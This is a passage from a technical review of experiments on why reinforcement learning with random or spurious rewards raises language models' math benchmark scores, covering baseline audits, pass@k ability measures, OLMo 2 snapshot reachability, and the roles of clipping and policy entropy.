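The study's standard set-up also removed some published gains almost entirely. Open-RS3, a small model that its developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, averaged 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, against 28.7% for the model it started from. Its developers had reported 46.7%. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) later measured 30.9% for Open-RS3 in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, so both teams found the published score to be about 16 to 17 points too high.

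Not every published score was too high. Tu and colleagues compared reported results for several trained models with averages over 32 samples per question. Polaris-7B averaged 6.1 points below its reported score on the 2024 AIME but 4.6 points above it on the AMC set, and DAPO-Qwen-32B averaged 1.6 points above its reported score on AIME. Differences in prompts and sampling settings are a better explanation for the inflated scores than averaging over many samples, which Tu and colleagues partly blame. Averaging makes a score steadier without raising it.

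### What a low starting score leaves unexplained

The 6.5-point figure for random rewards combines results from two test set-ups, with the untrained score taken from *A Sober Look* and the trained score from *Spurious Rewards*. If the better set-up also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the full gain would remain.

Indirect evidence suggests that this doesn't happen with correct rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards. These models scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues measured in their own set-up. Training probably teaches the model to cope with an awkward prompt, so a better prompt raises its score less. The three models still beat the untrained model by 12 to 15 points in the same test, so correct rewards produce a real gain on MATH-500 even from a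 fair starting score.

There is no comparable evidence for random rewards. The direct test would be to compare the model's best score across the same set of prompts before and after random-reward training. Shao and colleagues have released trained models, so other researchers could run it.

Shao and colleagues knew that the starting score was sensitive to the prompt, and they report that their results held across several prompts. This answers the suspicion that the effect depends on one unlucky prompt, but the gain can hardly be the same size for all of them. A 21.4-point gain from the 68.8% that the filler text produced would bring the model to 90.2%, far above anything it achieved with correct rewards.

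A low starting score also cannot explain the differences between rewards. Every run began from the same untrained model, so correcting its score changes all the gains by the same amount and leaves correct rewards 7.7 points ahead of random ones. If training only taught the model to handle the test, the runs with all five rewards should have levelled off at about the same score.

The audit also leaves part of the original puzzle unexplained. Shao and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so the model's behaviour under that prompt did improve. A format reward could plausibly teach a model to put its answers in boxes, but random rewards carry no information about boxes, chat templates or mathematics. OLMo2-7B had a very low starting score, so it presumably had plenty to learn about the format too, yet random rewards did little for it.

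## The view that a capable model can improve without an informative reward

On this view, a model that already does a task fairly well can improve under a reward that carries no information, whichever company built the model and whether or not the answers leaked into its training data. Random rewards may have done little for OLMo2-7B because it was bad at the problems, solving only 9.0% of MATH-500 before training, against 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If so, a Llama model should gain from spurious rewards on new problems that it handles well, which couldn't happen if the gains came only from leaked answers. A Qwen model should gain nothing on tasks that it handles badly.

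### Measuring ability by pass@k

Wu and colleagues proposed this view in *Mirage or Method?* in August 2025 and presented it at the conference ICLR in 2026. (They are not the Fudan team, whose lead author has the same surname.) They call the match between a model's abilities and a task *model-task alignment*, and they measure it by pass@k. They sample $n$ responses to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ include at least one correct one:

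$$\text{pass@}k=\text{average over problems of}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For a problem with 4 correct responses out of 16, pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is 96%.

The team trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They used the same mathematics training collection as Shao and colleagues, and for logic they used easy puzzles from SynLogic, a computer-generated collection of 35 puzzle types. They then tested on other SynLogic puzzles, on the multi-step reasoning questions of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and on KOR-Bench, whose questions state new rules for the model to apply. In KOR-Bench's Operation category the rules define unfamiliar arithmetic operations, and in its Counterfactual category they describe a world where familiar facts are different.

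Measured by pass@k, Qwen was strong at mathematics and Llama was weak. Both models were strong on two of the logic tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, and weak on the rest. The completion test showed no sign of leakage for those two tasks. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the tasks.

| Model and task | Ability | Untrained | Correct rewards | Random | Incorrect label | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
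| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | strong | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, BBH | weak | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
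| Llama, Counterfactual | strong | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama, BBH | weak | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 36.4 |

Llama's results on Operation matter most here. Each of the three spurious rewards raised its score by 8 to 10 points, more than half of the 15.6-point gain from correct rewards. Llama is not a Qwen model. It had not memorised the questions, and it wrote no code on Operation before or after training with spurious rewards, so neither memorisation nor the coding habit can explain the gain.

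Two other kinds of training with little information also raised Llama's score on Operation but not on SynLogic. Test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards agreement with the majority answer, added 23.2 points on Operation, and training on one randomly chosen puzzle with its correct answer added 13.2. But correct rewards on the full training set raised both models' SynLogic scores, which had started near zero, by 20 points or more.

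The ability view is also consistent with the small gains that Wu and colleagues at Fudan saw on RandomCalculation, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B isn't especially strong at that task.

### Results that ability does not predict

The results do not divide neatly between strong and weak tasks, partly because the team set no numerical cut-off. Random rewards added 8.8 points to Llama's score on Operation, which the team counts as a success on a strong task, but they also added 8.7 points to Qwen's score on SynLogic, a weak task on which the theory predicts no real gain.

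BBH is harder to reconcile with this view. Untrained Qwen scored 45.2% on it, higher than on any task in the strong group, yet random rewards lowered its score by 12.5 points. Pass@k may rank the tasks differently from a single attempt, but a model that answers nearly half the questions correctly on the first try is not obviously unfamiliar with the task.

Counterfactual adds little support. Incorrect labels lowered both models' scores on it, and Llama started too close to the maximum to gain much. Llama's 0.8-point gain from random rewards amounts to about two questions, since each question is worth 0.4 points. The clean evidence in this study therefore comes mainly from Operation.

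The low starting score is also a problem on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same untrained Qwen model. All three spurious-reward runs ended below that score, while the run with correct rewards ended above it. The result for random rewards also differs from that of Shao and colleagues, who saw no clear improvement in this model. In their experiments, the model did better when it switched from code to prose. In the *Mirage or Method?* run with random rewards, accuracy rose even though code became slightly more common, going from 89.1% of answers to 94.2%.

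One reason ability might matter is that a capable model's most common answer is usually right. Training that only made the model more consistent would then move its single-attempt score towards its majority-vote score. The figures for Qwen fit this fairly well. Before training, a vote among 16 answers scored 54.2% on MATH-500 and 46.0% on Operation, and after training with random rewards, single answers scored 57.5% and 53.6%. Llama's results on Operation also fit, with 73.6% for the vote and 69.2% for single answers after random rewards. But on MATH-500, the vote would have raised Llama's score from 32.5% to 46.3%, while random rewards lowered it to 26.8%, so greater consistency can't be the whole explanation.

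### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues published a mathematical argument for the ability view in December 2025. They consider a group of $G$ rollouts, $n$ of them correct, and ask how much of the push towards the correct ones remains when a fair coin flip determines the rewards.

To measure the push, they subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and add up the results for the correct rollouts. With accurate rewards the mean is $n/G$, so the total is

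$$S_{\text{ideal}}=n\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right).$$

With random rewards, the correct rollouts' total, $S$, depends on which rollouts the coin rewards. The paper calls the shortfall, $S_{\text{ideal}}-S$, the *damage*. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, which makes the ideal total 3. If the coin rewards seven of the correct rollouts and one of the wrong ones, the mean reward is 0.5, the correct rollouts total $7-12\times0.5=1$, and the damage is $3-1=2$.

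Averaged over all possible coin tosses, the damage and its variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{damage})=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

For groups of 16 this gives:

| Correct rollouts | Ideal push | Expected damage | Expected push that remains | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
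| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models suffer less damage under random rewards and are therefore more likely to improve. But under the formula, expected damage falls with ability only once more than half of the rollouts are correct, because the formula is symmetric around that point. A model that gets 2 of 16 rollouts right suffers as little expected damage as one that gets 14 right.

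The expected damage also equals the ideal push in every row, because advantages under random rewards average zero for both right and wrong responses. A strong model loses less because accurate rewards would have given it less push. Subtracting the damage from the ideal push leaves zero for every model, so the formula doesn't explain why a strong model should improve on average and a weak one shouldn't.

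A further theorem distinguishes strong models from weak ones. It divides the damage according to which error is more common in a group, rewarding wrong rollouts or leaving correct ones unrewarded. When 14 of 16 rollouts are correct, the coin on average rewards one wrong rollout and leaves seven correct ones unrewarded. Chen and colleagues argue that a strong model benefits because training rarely reinforces its wrong answers. Training does rarely reinforce them, but the unrewarded correct answers receive negative advantages, and the average push is still zero.

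The model better explains why some accuracy curves are smoother. The standard deviation measures how far chance pushes the language model towards or away from its correct answers in a given group, and it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that models starting near 70% had smoother accuracy curves than models starting near 50%. But the predicted difference is small, since the standard deviation for a single problem falls only from 1.00 at 50% accuracy to about 0.92 at 70%.

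The score can change on average even if the average push is zero, because each update changes the model that produces the next rollouts. Something in that process could favour capable models. Chen and colleagues reject clipping and lower entropy as direct causes of the gains, so their account needs a mechanism that favours capable models, and the damage formula doesn't include one.

### A distilled Llama model and QwQ-32B

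Chen and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence than the formula. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on responses from R1, which made it much better at mathematics. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became so large that performance collapsed. The model also improved with clipping, and Chen and colleagues describe the gains as comparable to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards had not helped ordinary Llama models in Shao and colleagues' experiments, but these results show that the Llama family isn't immune to the effect.

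The result doesn't rule out leaked answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500. They argue that contamination can't explain the gains, because the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may be contaminated too and didn't improve as much. But that model is a weak counterexample, because Shao and colleagues found that it did improve on MATH-500 under random rewards, after a slow start.

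In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME competitions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had gained from random rewards on easier problems, fluctuated over 20 passes through the data without improving much. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily in the early passes. This is what the ability view predicts, because it concerns how well a model handles the particular problems, and a model can be strong on one set and weak on another.

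The QwQ-32B results extend the evidence to a larger model but not to another family, since QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. QwQ improved even though it had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues had found that such models barely improved under any reward, so QwQ's gains suggest that their finding depends on the model or the training problems.

### Reachability in OLMo 2

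In a comparison of different models, other differences between them could explain the results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* avoids much of this uncertainty by comparing snapshots of one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, on arithmetic word problems that the researchers generated from templates. One problem might ask how much change Victor gets from $84 after buying three pages at $8 each.

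A snapshot's current accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how much it could gain. Snapshots from 462 billion and 839 billion tokens into pretraining both scored 3.5%. With correct rewards, the best of four runs reached 8.5% from the earlier snapshot and 55.0% from the later one. The researchers therefore distinguish performance from *reachability*, the highest average performance that training can bring a model to from its current state, given a fixed budget and a set of permitted methods:

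$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $B$ is the training budget, $\mathcal{A}$ is a permitted training method, and $J$ is the accuracy after training. The average is over the randomness in training, and the supremum corresponds to the best permitted method.

If the permitted methods never use the correct answers, any improvement must come from what the model already contains and the information in the prompts. Random-reward training is one such method. The researchers prove that replacing the answer key with any other would leave the training unchanged, apart from chance. The average gain from random rewards is therefore a lower limit on how far the model could improve without the correct answers.

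Three snapshots illustrate the pattern that the researchers found. They call the stages *dormant*, *receptive* and *autodidactic*, or self-taught.

| Snapshot | Stage | Untrained accuracy | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens into pretraining | Dormant | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | Receptive | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
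| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Autodidactic | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

Four of the eight runs produced the 26.8-point gain, and the other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%.

The later snapshots had trained on GSM8K-style practice material during mid-training, but the test problems were new. The result therefore illustrates a gain that depends on a familiar skill rather than on remembered answers. Random rewards also raised the average score of a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, from 30.0% to 47.7% near the end of its mid-training. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B gained little from random rewards at any of four snapshots, although correct rewards worked well at the last one.

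### Training two snapshots on the same rollouts

In Chen and colleagues' model, the damage depends only on which rollouts are correct and which ones the coin toss rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* tested whether the model being trained also matters by holding the rollouts fixed. It collected rollouts from two snapshots, one at the end of pretraining and one 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and assigned rewards by coin toss. It then trained both snapshots on each set of rollouts, with identical rewards, and repeated the whole procedure 16 times.

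| Source of the responses | Snapshot trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Highest final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

In one run, the mid-training snapshot reached 80.0% by learning from randomly rewarded responses of a model that scored 2.5%, so the result evidently depends on more than the quality of those responses.

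The statistics support a narrower claim than the averages suggest. Only one of the six planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, both snapshots trained on the earlier one's responses, and the mid-training snapshot's score changed by an average of 13.6 points in either direction, against 1.8 for the earlier snapshot. The mid-training snapshot gained more than the earlier one in six of the 16 pairs and less in nine. The experiment therefore shows that training changes the mid-training snapshot's score more, but not that it improves the score more often.

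The scoring method also partly explains the low starting scores. Some responses solved the problem and then invented another question, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the invented part. When the researchers ignored everything after the invented question, the end-of-pretraining snapshot started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, while the mid-training snapshot started at 14.5%. By this measure, random rewards raised the mid-training snapshot to about 39%, roughly where the end-of-pretraining snapshot had started, and lowered the end-of-pretraining snapshot to between 21% and 29%. Random rewards may have brought back an ability that the first stretch of mid-training had hidden.

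But learning the requested answer format doesn't explain the high scores. Across all the mid-training snapshots, 15 random-reward runs on the arithmetic problems ended at 50% or more. Eleven of them scored zero under a strict rule that also required the answer on a separate, specially marked line. These 11 mostly gave the right number in some other form.

### Random tokens instead of questions

The researchers next removed the mathematics from the training prompts. In one version, they replaced each question with random tokens but kept the surrounding instruction, which told the model to solve a math problem and show its reasoning. In a second version, the whole prompt consisted of random tokens. They did 32 training runs on each version with random rewards, starting from the snapshot taken 50 billion tokens into mid-training, and tested the results on real problems. Before this training,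 the snapshot scored 20.5% on those problems.

With the instruction, one run reached 68.5%. Four of the 32 runs gained more than ten points, but eight fell to 5% or lower, and the average dropped to 17.5%. Without the instruction, every run ended between 14.5% and 23.0%. Training on the real questions was no better than training on random tokens with the instruction. Of the 32 runs on real questions, three gained more than ten points, 15 fell to 5% or lower, and the average was 14.0%.

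An instruction that names the task therefore seems to be enough to make the model produce behaviour that random updates can strengthen or destroy, even when there is nothing to solve. The two versions also used somewhat different sets of random tokens, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. Eight runs each with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had a similarly wide spread when the prompt kept the instruction. Qwen's runs ended between 0% and 91.5%, and its average rose from 44.3% to 50.8%. One Llama run reached 64.0%, but Llama's average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%.

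### Average gains and best runs

The 26.8-point gain is the largest among the twelve mid-training snapshots, and the average score fell at four of them, by up to 11.8 points. Across all 96 mid-training runs, random rewards added an average of 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points at the end of pretraining. On average, the "autodidactic" stage therefore responds no better to random rewards than the stage before it. However, 15 of the 96 mid-training runs ended at 50% or more, compared with none of the 200 pretraining runs with random rewards. Another 20 mid-training runs passed 50% at some point and then fell back below it.

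The researchers' main charts plot the best run at each snapshot, which makes the stages look more distinct than the averages do. Choosing the best run also reintroduces the correct answers, because someone has to use them to grade the runs. The researchers calculate that picking one of eight runs conveys at most three bits of information about the answers, but at the snapshot with the 26.8-point gain, that choice is the difference between a model that scores 2.5% and one that scores 77.5%. Anyone without the correct answers would have to pick a run at random and could expect only the average result.

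The researchers also used the same snapshots to test whether ability is enough. They asked questions about invented people and cities, such as where someone's teacher lives, and put the necessary facts in the prompt. Because the facts were invented, no answer could have leaked. The four mid-training snapshots they tested were already fairly good at the task, scoring between 46.5% and 66.0%. Correct rewards raised all four to 99% or higher. Random rewards lowered the average score at every snapshot by 7 to 37 points, although single runs reached about 80% at three of the four. A capable model can improve under random rewards, but on this task it usually got worse.

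## What moves a model when the reward is random

A coin toss is as likely to reward any response as to penalise it, yet training on coin tosses raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by more than 20 points. Either part of the algorithm pushes training in a consistent direction regardless of the rewards, or the model drifts by chance and some runs happen to improve. Researchers have tested both explanations on the same model and reached opposite conclusions.

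Random rewards push correct answers down as often as up on average, so the fact that most rewarded answers are correct does not explain why random rewards work. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and coin flips select eight of the 16 for reward. On average, the rewarded group contains six correct rollouts and two wrong ones, and so does the unrewarded group. Each rewarded rollout has an advantage of +1 and each unrewarded one has −1, so on average six correct rollouts are pushed up and six are pushed down.

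### How clipping can favour likely responses

Shao and colleagues calculate how clipping changes the average push on a token when its advantage is random. Here $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling, and $\varepsilon$ is the width of the clip. Clipping removes a token's contribution to the update if the advantage is positive and $\rho$ is above $1+\varepsilon$, or if the advantage is negative and $\rho$ is below $1-\varepsilon$.

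Let $\mu$ be the probability of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of the positive advantages. Since advantages average zero, the negative ones contribute exactly $-\mu$. The average gradient for a token is then

$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

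Inside the clipping range, upward and downward pushes cancel. Clipping removes the upward pushes above the range and the downward pushes below it. The calculation assumes that a token's advantage is independent of its ratio. This is reasonable here because each rollout contributes to only one update, so any earlier change in its tokens' probabilities came from other rollouts.

So far, clipping only pulls tokens back towards the probability they had at sampling. It can favour likely tokens because a probability can't exceed 1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the limits are:

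| Probability at sampling | Clipping pulls the token up below | Clipping pulls the token down above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.08, which is impossible |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

A token with probability 0.9 can never reach its upper clipping limit, while one with probability 0.1 reaches it after gaining two percentage points. Shao and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for unlikely tokens to gain probability, and that over many updates probability shifts toward whatever the model already tended to write, such as code.

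Lambert, in Interconnects, connects this idea to earlier work on DAPO. DAPO reported that under correct rewards, the upper limit kept unlikely tokens from gaining much probability, and the model's responses became nearly identical. DAPO raised the upper limit to counter this.

The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it raises the probability of unlikely tokens that have become even less likely. Clipping can therefore concentrate probability on likely tokens only if the upper limit's effect is stronger.

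### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed clipping from random-reward training in three ways:

- They deleted the clip from the program and kept eight updates per batch.
- They used all 1,024 rollouts of a batch for a single update.
- They sampled rollouts for eight prompts at a time instead of 64, which also left a single update per batch.

With only one update per batch, no token can reach a limit.

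The run with clipping gained about 21 points and used more code. None of the three runs without clipping did the same within 650 steps. The average probability the model gave the tokens in its own responses rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as the derivation predicts.

The researchers then ran each version for 200 steps with several random seeds. Runs with clipping improved consistently, while runs without it showed no meaningful gain on average. But when they simply deleted the clip, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high scores. Results for the versions with one update per batch stayed within a narrow range.

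Those stable runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because random rewards act slowly at first and the runs made only 200 updates in 200 steps. A run with clipping makes that many in its first 25 steps. Only the version with the clip deleted allows a fair comparison. In that comparison, runs improved more reliably with clipping, but some improved without it.

### Four algorithms under random rewards

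Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), used random rewards to test the training algorithms. When rewards are random, every version of the model earns the same reward on average. An algorithm that follows the true gradient of the expected reward should therefore leave the average score across seeds unchanged.

One study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms: PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REBEL. PPO and GRPO both use clipping. RLOO, a form of the classic policy-gradient method REINFORCE, subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other rollouts in the group, without clipping or dividing by the standard deviation. REBEL takes pairs of responses and adjusts the model until the difference in their log-probability changes matches the difference in their rewards.

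RLOO and REBEL improved the model only with correct rewards and left its performance flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed its performance considerably under random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. This supports the idea that something in GRPO changes the model even when the reward is random. But if clipping reliably amplified useful behaviors in Qwen, the score should have risen with most seeds.

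The team also tested a *two-armed bandit*, a problem without language in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs. Both options had the same average payoff. REINFORCE did not shift toward either option, but GRPO shifted toward whichever one it had been more likely to choose at the start.

Oertell and colleagues argue that shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation bias training towards likely choices. For coin-toss rewards, clipping is the likelier cause, because advantages still average zero after normalisation divides them by the standard deviation. The bandit result is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't establish how strong the bias is in a language model or whether it improves answers.

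### Clipping is rare, and runs without it can improve

Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings as Shao and colleagues but got different results. The score sometimes declined with clipping and often improved without it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

They also tightened the clip, with six runs each at $\varepsilon=0.15$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Some runs failed to improve, and the rest ended near 70% regardless of the setting. A tighter clip mainly made the successful runs more alike. When they halved the group size to eight rollouts, most runs improved, but the results varied more.

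It is easier to explain why the runs ended at similar scores, near 70%, if they were recovering an ability the model already had. When Wu and colleagues at Fudan gave the untrained model the MATH-500 questions as plain text, it scored 72.2%.

Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that clipping is too weak to matter. They compare the size of the unclipped objective, summed over the tokens of a rollout, with the amount by which the upper limit changes it:

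$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left|\sum_t \rho_t A\right|}{\mathbb{E}\left|\sum_{t:\,\rho_t>1+\varepsilon}(1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\,A\right|}\ \ge\ 17.15.$$

The figure of 17.15 assumes rollouts of 4,096 tokens, groups of 16, and clipping at the upper limit on 0.1% of tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

### The step size behind the figure of 17

The bound also depends on a step size $\eta$, which Chen and colleagues set to $5\times10^{-7}$, the learning rate of the training run. In their theory, one update changes the probability of a token $a$ according to

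$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\tilde A(a)\big),$$

where $\tilde A(a)$ adds up the advantages of the rollouts that contain the token at that point, then divides by the group size and by the token's probability. Here $\eta$ determines how far an update moves the *probabilities*. A learning rate determines how far the optimiser moves the *weights*.

There is no general rule for converting the learning rate into $\eta$. Each weight affects many tokens, so billions of tiny changes can add up to a large change in one probability. AdamW, the usual optimiser, also rescales the gradients before applying the learning rate. Theorists often treat a GRPO update as a step of this kind, which is defensible as an approximation, but using the learning rate as the value of $\eta$ is much harder to defend.

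The measured rate of clipping suggests the real steps were larger than the formula's. With $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$, one step of the formula could take a token past the upper clipping limit only if its probability was below about 1.4 in a million. Tokens that unlikely should seldom appear in a response, yet clipping affected about one token in a thousand.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the step size grows. With the other values unchanged, doubling $\eta$ lowers the guaranteed ratio from 17 to about 4.6. Quadrupling it brings the ratio below 1, where the bound no longer rules out a large effect from clipping, although the effect may still be small.

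### Small pushes and large noise

Even if the ratio of 17 is right, it compares the sizes of the two effects in a typical rollout, not their totals over a whole run. The unclipped part averages zero under random rewards, so over $n$ independent updates its total size grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt n$, while the total from a push that always points the same way grows in proportion to $n$.

A small bias could dominate a long run, because random noise partly cancels across updates. Suppose each update contains noise of size 17 and a consistent push of size 1 from clipping. After 289 updates, each has moved the model by about 289 units. After 2,400 updates, the number in Shao and colleagues' 300 training steps, the push has contributed 2,400 units and the noise about 830.

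This example favors clipping, because the correction also depends on random advantages and won't always point the same way. If only a tenth of the correction is consistent, that part adds up to 240 units over 2,400 updates, and the noise remains larger throughout. The true ratio could also be well above 17, which is only a lower bound. So the ratio can't settle the question.

Noise could also raise the average score without any bias in the updates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% under a prompt that kept it well below its best. If a random change were equally likely to remove the prompt's bad effect and take the model to 70%, or to damage it slightly and take it to 45%, the average would rise to 57.5%. This would fit the runs that ended near 70% with or without clipping, but not the flat scores under RLOO or the lack of an average gain in Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping.

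### Policy entropy under random rewards

Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues agree that clipping under random rewards makes the model more certain of what it already tends to write. *Policy entropy* measures how varied the model's sampled responses are. At a single position, it is

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

which is zero if the model is certain of the next token. With two options, it is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.33 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

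In Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. A widely used approximation predicts no change in either case, because random advantages are unrelated to how likely a response was. The approximation omits clipping and the smaller, second-order effects of each update.

Chen and colleagues calculated the second-order effect for training without clipping. With two options, entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is above that. They also sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training questions and estimated the corresponding quantity for full responses. For 358 of the questions, the estimate implied rising entropy, consistent with what happened in training.

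Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of the upper and lower clipping limits. The upper limit lowers entropy by restricting further increases in the probability of unlikely tokens that have become more likely, and the lower limit raises entropy by restricting further decreases for unlikely tokens that have become less likely. When both limits were set at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell under random rewards. This result supplies the step missing from Shao and colleagues' derivation.

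Whether random rewards raise or lower entropy depends on how the pretrained model distributes probability. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave a single token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions. A Qwen2.5 model with randomly initialised weights spreads probability almost evenly, and its entropy barely changed under random rewards, even with much tighter clipping.

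Park and colleagues also tested whether clipping matters in a real network with AdamW. They gave Qwen2.5-3B one ordinary update, then copied the model, the optimiser's internal state and the remaining data. They made the second update several times from this copy, each time with different clipping limits switched on.

| Limits in the second update | Entropy compared with no clipping |
|---|---|
| Lower only | +0.00054 |
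| Upper only | −0.00157 |
| Both | −0.00094 |

The figures are averages over 18 such comparisons, all using advantages from correct rewards. The change from one update is tiny, but a training run contains thousands of updates. Clipping can therefore steer a model, at least towards less varied output, even if it affects few tokens.

A model's output can become less varied without becoming more accurate. Park and colleagues found that random rewards also lowered entropy in small Llama and OLMo models, families whose scores mostly did not improve in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Park and colleagues suggest that falling entropy drives the gains from random rewards, but it can't be sufficient. Shao and colleagues' account is consistent with this, since concentrating on likely behaviour helps only if that behaviour tends to produce right answers.

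Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy has no direct causal effect on performance. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on hard AIME problems with clipping, entropy fell and accuracy got worse in one of the runs. When they trained the same model without clipping, entropy rose, but accuracy still improved in some runs.

### Training a model to be more certain

Some methods deliberately lower entropy without an answer key. Chen and colleagues review several, including *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, both from the audit of starting scores. Gao and colleagues reported gains from minimising entropy on a single unlabelled example. If clipping under random rewards also lowers entropy, it may be an accidental version of these methods.

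Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the relationship between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ in ordinary RLVR:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,\qquad a>0.$$

Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a maximum of $b-a$ when entropy is zero. On this curve, a model that becomes certain too early has no room left to improve.

The curve describes training with informative rewards, where the model becomes more certain partly because it learns which answers are right, so it doesn't show that certainty by itself improves answers. The starting scores in the two audited papers were probably too low as well. *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only to produce *more* varied output also raised its score. If raising and lowering entropy both help, the gains may come mostly from moving the model away from a poor starting state.

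### Why the experiments disagree, and how to decide

The February 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper came out two months after Chen and colleagues' paper and still presents clipping as the explanation. The three sets of experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B differ in several ways.

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
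| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $1\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Random rewards with clipping | Consistent gains | Up or down, depending on the seed | Some runs improved, others declined |
| Random rewards without clipping | No average gain, but some high scores | Flat, using other algorithms | Often improved |

Oertell and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, a quarter of what the model can handle. Chen and colleagues therefore think the published results can't be directly compared.

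Their own study is much closer to Shao and colleagues', but it used different software, verl, with its default prompt. They say that Shao and colleagues' prompt left out the instruction to put the answer in a box. However, Shao and colleagues list a default prompt that includes this instruction, so it is unclear how much the prompts differed. Even a small difference could matter, because the untrained model's score depends heavily on the prompt, and random updates have less room to improve a higher starting score and more room to lower it.

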